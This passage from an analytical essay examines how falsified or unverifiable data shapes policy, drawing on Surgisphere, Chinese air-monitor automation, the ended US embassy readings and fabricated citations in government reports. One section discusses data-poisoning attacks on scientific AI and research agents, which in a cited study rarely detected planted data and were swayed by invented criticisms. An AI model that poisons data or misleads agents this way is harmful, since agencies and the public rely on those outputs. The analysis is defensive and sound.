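WHO could not have known this in May, and if the drug had saved lives, the same pause would have delayed the proof. The later results also covered only patients already in hospital, so they did not settle whether the drugs could prevent Covid-19, which a trial called COPCOV was testing. MORU, a tropical medicine research unit, reports that Britain's drug regulator paused enrolment in the British part of COPCOV immediately after the Lancet paper. Regulators in France and several other countries asked researchers to pause trials too. Because the prevention question was still open, delaying COPCOV was more likely than WHO's pause to hold back useful knowledge.

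This is strong evidence that unverifiable data can change policy quickly, but it isn't evidence about attacks on AI, because the decision-makers were responding to a journal article and the motive for supplying the data remains unclear.

### When China automated its air monitors

The Surgisphere case concerns a few decisions by a few committees. Economists have studied how false data affects a whole population by examining what happens when falsification suddenly becomes harder.

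Chinese cities once reported their own air pollution, and some officials kept the figures low. As part of the "war on pollution", the government then introduced automatic monitors that reported in real time. According to ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of conference slides, the national network built between 2013 and 2015 had about 1,500 stations in 367 cities. The switch happened on different days in different places, which created a series of natural experiments.

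Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used 654 regression discontinuity designs to measure the effect. This method looks for a sudden break at a known point. A simple version describes the reported pollution on day *t* as

*y*ₜ = *g*(*t*) + *τD*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *g* is a smooth trend, *D*ₜ is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, and *e*ₜ is random variation. The number of interest is *τ*, the size of the break. The real air has no reason to become dirtier on the day that a new monitor starts reporting. Bad weather could coincide with the switch in one city, but it is unlikely to do so in hundreds of comparisons with different dates.

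Reported PM10 levels rose 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, the old ones had been about 26% too low (1/1.35 ≈ 0.74).

Greenstone and colleagues write of "suspected" tampering, and part of the increase could have an innocent cause, such as a difference between the old and new instruments. The increase lasted, which rules out a brief technical fault but not a permanent difference in calibration. The earlier study by Ghanem and Zhang makes tampering more plausible, because an instrument with a constant error would not produce a surplus of days just inside the blue-sky limit. Neither study shows how much of the 35% increase was deliberate.

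After automation, the public responded to the new figures by searching online more often for face masks and air filters. Greenstone and colleagues describe such searches as strong predictors of purchases, and conclude that the earlier, biased information had led people to spend too little on protecting themselves. The cost-loss rule shows how underreporting has this effect. Suppose someone wears a mask whenever the reported PM10 level passes 150 micrograms per cubic metre. If every report is 26% too low, that person wears the mask only when the true level passes about 200, and goes without it on days when the level is between 150 and 200.

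Publicity about the new monitors may have prompted some of the searches, and people may have taken the same number more seriously because it came from a different source. Either way, people appear to have acted differently once they had better data. This is the strongest evidence here that falsely low readings can change the choices of ordinary people as well as officials, although it is based on searches rather than the number of masks worn.

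False readings can also distort the evaluation of a policy after officials stop falsifying them. Suppose a city reported a PM10 level of 100 when the true level was 135, and a clean-air programme then cut the true level by 20% to 108. Once the city reports honestly, its official figure rises from 100 to 108. An analyst who trusted the old figure would conclude that pollution had risen by 8% and might recommend ending a programme that worked. A model trained on the whole series would learn the same false increase unless someone corrected for the earlier false readings.

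Under-reporting continued after monitoring was automated. The ABFER slides discuss a later study of how local authorities formed corrupt ties with the contractors who ran pollution monitors. In their summary of its findings, a reform led to new procurement, then under-reporting, then changes in enforcement. The 35% jump therefore measures what one change exposed at one time, and doesn't guarantee that later readings were free of manipulation.

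### When the embassy readings stopped

Independent measurements are useful partly because local officials and companies know that someone can compare their figures with another source. The United States began publishing air quality readings from its Beijing embassy in 2008 and later did the same at more than 80 embassies and consulates. Scientists used these readings to check local data. Bhargav Krishna, an air pollution expert in New Delhi, called them "well-calibrated and unbiased" in *Scientists around the globe raise concerns*, an Associated Press report in The Independent.

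An earlier study suggests that publishing air-quality readings reduced pollution. According to Technology Networks' *Air Pollution Reduced When U.S. Embassies Around the World Installed Monitors*, Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze used satellite-based estimates for more than 450 cities in 136 countries and found that the embassy programme lowered fine-particle levels by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. They valued the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million a year for the median city with a monitor in 2019. Credible figures may have led residents to put pressure on their governments and made it easier for governments to justify new rules.

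In March 2025 the State Department stopped sharing the readings, citing a lack of funds, but told embassies to keep their monitors running. The monitors may therefore have kept collecting the same data, which the public could no longer see.

In a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, Zoe Yiyuan Zhou, a climate researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues studied how the end of embassy monitoring affected air pollution in 46 cities. The NPR report *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (Texas Public Radio) describes the results. The team used satellite data throughout because there were no ground readings after the monitoring stopped. Pollution showed no significant trend in the 300 days before then. In the following months the satellite measure rose by 24% to 33%, peaking after three or four months and then falling somewhat.

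The researchers estimate that this corresponds to an increase of only about 4% in PM2.5, the fine particles that can enter the lungs and bloodstream. Satellites observe haze through the full depth of the air, while people breathe the air near the ground, so the two percentages describe different quantities, and the lower one is relevant for health. In a city with an average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, 4% would be 2 micrograms, which is about the low end of the reduction that Jha and La Nauze attributed to the monitors. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies depend on converting satellite observations into estimates of ground-level pollution.

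The design cannot show why pollution rose. Companies may have spent less on pollution control because they expected less scrutiny, or governments may have enforced rules less strictly. Something unrelated, such as weather or industry, may also have changed across many countries in mid-2025. This is harder to rule out than in China, where the date of automation varied from place to place, because the embassy readings all stopped together. Pollution rose more in cities with fewer alternative monitors, as one would expect if lost scrutiny was the cause. But the largest increases were in Southeast Asia, including Manila, Rangoon and Vientiane, so a regional cause is also possible.

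The study also does not show that anyone falsified data. Without the embassy readings, it cannot establish whether local agencies became less honest in their own reports. It offers suggestive evidence that a public check affects behaviour and that some of the benefit disappears when the check ends. Zhou suspects that the partial recovery reflects new monitoring by individuals and local governments, but that explanation is also untested.

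### Invented references in government reports

False information can also enter a policy document through its references, without anyone intending to deceive. *Distributed Denial of Science* points to fabricated citations in several policy documents as a sign that officials and their contractors already use AI to prepare such documents.

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again commission. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The White House blamed formatting and replaced the report with a corrected version. In October the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on penalties in the welfare system, after a university researcher found that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte's corrected report disclosed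 the use of a language model.

These were errors, not attacks. A language model can produce a realistic title, journal and list of authors for a paper that nobody wrote, because it generates likely text and does not look up references unless it has a tool to do so. Anyone who tries to open the reference will notice the fault, so it is much easier to find than altered values in a real dataset.

In both cases officials said that the substance of the report had not changed. The conclusions may have rested on other evidence, or some may have lost their support without anyone reconsidering them. Finding out would require tracing each recommendation to the studies behind it. The corrections are evidence that false citations reached official documents, but not that any of them changed a decision.

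### Are attacks on scientific AI rare or unseen?

The researchers who study these attacks do not describe a case in which an attacker corrupted a scientific AI system, its output changed as a result, and a public body made a different decision because of it. *Distributed Denial of Science* calls the poisoning of public datasets for research agents "so far unobserved", and Mahendran and colleagues knew of no attack on AI weather forecasts outside theoretical settings. Neither statement covers every scientific field, and an intelligence agency or a company might know of an attack it has not disclosed.

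One explanation is that successful attacks are rare, because an attack has to pass several obstacles before it changes a decision. Suppose half of all attempts get false data into a system, half of those change its output enough to matter, and half of those survive human review. If a quarter of the remaining cases concern a decision close to its threshold, about 3% of attempts will succeed. These numbers are invented, but any similar chain of obstacles would stop most attempts.

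There are easier ways to get a false result, such as heating a thermometer or filling a sample bottle from the tap. Many scientific AI systems are also new. ECMWF and NOAA, for example, began running AI forecasts as regular services only in 2025.

The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody notices them. In the study of 450 runs by research agents, the agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6%. If each real attack also had a 6% chance of discovery, the chance that nobody had noticed any of them would be about one half after 11 attacks (0.94¹¹) and 5% after 48. Dozens of attacks could then have happened without any becoming public. The true chance of discovery is unknown, and it is probably higher for a false hurricane than for a false figure in an obscure table.

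The known cases of bad data support this concern to some extent. Amateur weather enthusiasts helped expose the suspicious temperatures in Paris, and questions from outside researchers prompted the review of Surgisphere's data. In both cases the numbers were unusually visible because money or an important medical question depended on them. A false reading that led a regulator to inspect the wrong factory would attract much less attention. If false data concealed a danger that never materialised, there would be no damage to investigate.

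A lack of evidence cannot by itself support the claim that hidden attacks are common. Better measurements can test that claim. Reported pollution levels in China jumped after monitoring was automated. If the instruments were comparable and officials had not been falsifying the data, automation should have made little difference. Public agencies could run similar tests by rechecking a random sample of the data behind past decisions, or by rerunning old forecasts with one data source removed at a time.

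For now, rarity seems the better explanation for the lack of known attacks that require detailed knowledge of a model, because few attackers would choose so difficult a method when simpler ones work. Cases in which falsified data happens to enter a model have more likely gone undetected. People already falsify environmental data for ordinary reasons, and agencies seldom trace a decision back to individual training records, so such data could cause real damage even though nobody set out to attack an AI system.

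### Trust after exposure

When false data comes to light, people may also lose trust in sound data from the same source. Agence France-Presse wrote that the Surgisphere scandal threatened to undermine confidence in two of the world's leading medical journals, according to Nation's *Covid-19*. This judgement is reasonable, but it does not show how many readers lost trust or whether doctors treated patients differently.

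Readers can also infer too much from a retraction. Withdrawing the Lancet paper removed one reason to think hydroxychloroquine was harmful, but it was not evidence that the drug was beneficial. Someone who had thought the drug was useless before reading the paper should have returned to that view.

Trust affects decisions even when every number is correct. Jha and La Nauze suggest that embassy readings worked partly because people may have found them more credible than local figures. An accurate reading may therefore do less good if it comes from a distrusted agency, which gives anyone who dislikes a measurement a reason to attack its source.

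Chinese officials tried to discredit air quality readings from the US embassy in Beijing, which showed worse pollution than the government was willing to reveal. According to The Independent's *Trump shuts down worldwide air quality monitoring program*, they argued that the readings were illegal, criticised the science behind them and pressed the embassy to stop publishing. Their reported objections did not include tampering, but an accusation of tampering could serve the same purpose. The embassy continued to publish, and China eventually built its own monitoring system and spent more on pollution control.

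An unproven accusation that data is false can change a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a district's air is dangerously polluted, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time reports that it is. The probability rises to 90%. The reading is genuine, but a factory owner persuades the regulator that there is a 50% chance someone invented it. If the regulator believes an invented reading would be high or low at random, the report raises the probability of dangerous pollution to only 70%. If the regulator believes a forger would always report high pollution, the probability rises to only 63%. In either case, a regulator who needs 80% certainty before ordering a factory to close will not act.

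The owner needs only a plausible story, such as that an unwelcome flood forecast or pollution map was the work of an attacker. Demonstrations of attacks on scientific AI can make that story believable, and the agency may not be able to disprove it. In the 450-run study, a forger's invented criticisms were enough to make some research agents question the genuine data.

An independent measurement is the best answer to a charge of tampering, but a second monitor is expensive, while making an accusation takes almost no effort. Agencies can reduce this imbalance by asking accusers to state what they think happened, because investigators can look for evidence of a specific act, such as heating a sensor or swapping samples.

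Stricter rules about evidence also have drawbacks. Ankita Achanta and Ther Aung had used the American embassy and consulate readings to study air quality and health in five Indian cities during the pandemic. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* accepted their paper but withdrew the acceptance after public access to the readings ended in March 2025, as Achanta and Aung (2025) explain in *Air quality indicators*. A requirement for public raw data would have kept both Surgisphere papers out of print, but here it blocked a study whose data had been public when the researchers used them. An archived copy with a hash published before access ended would have let the journal check the data and keep its rule.
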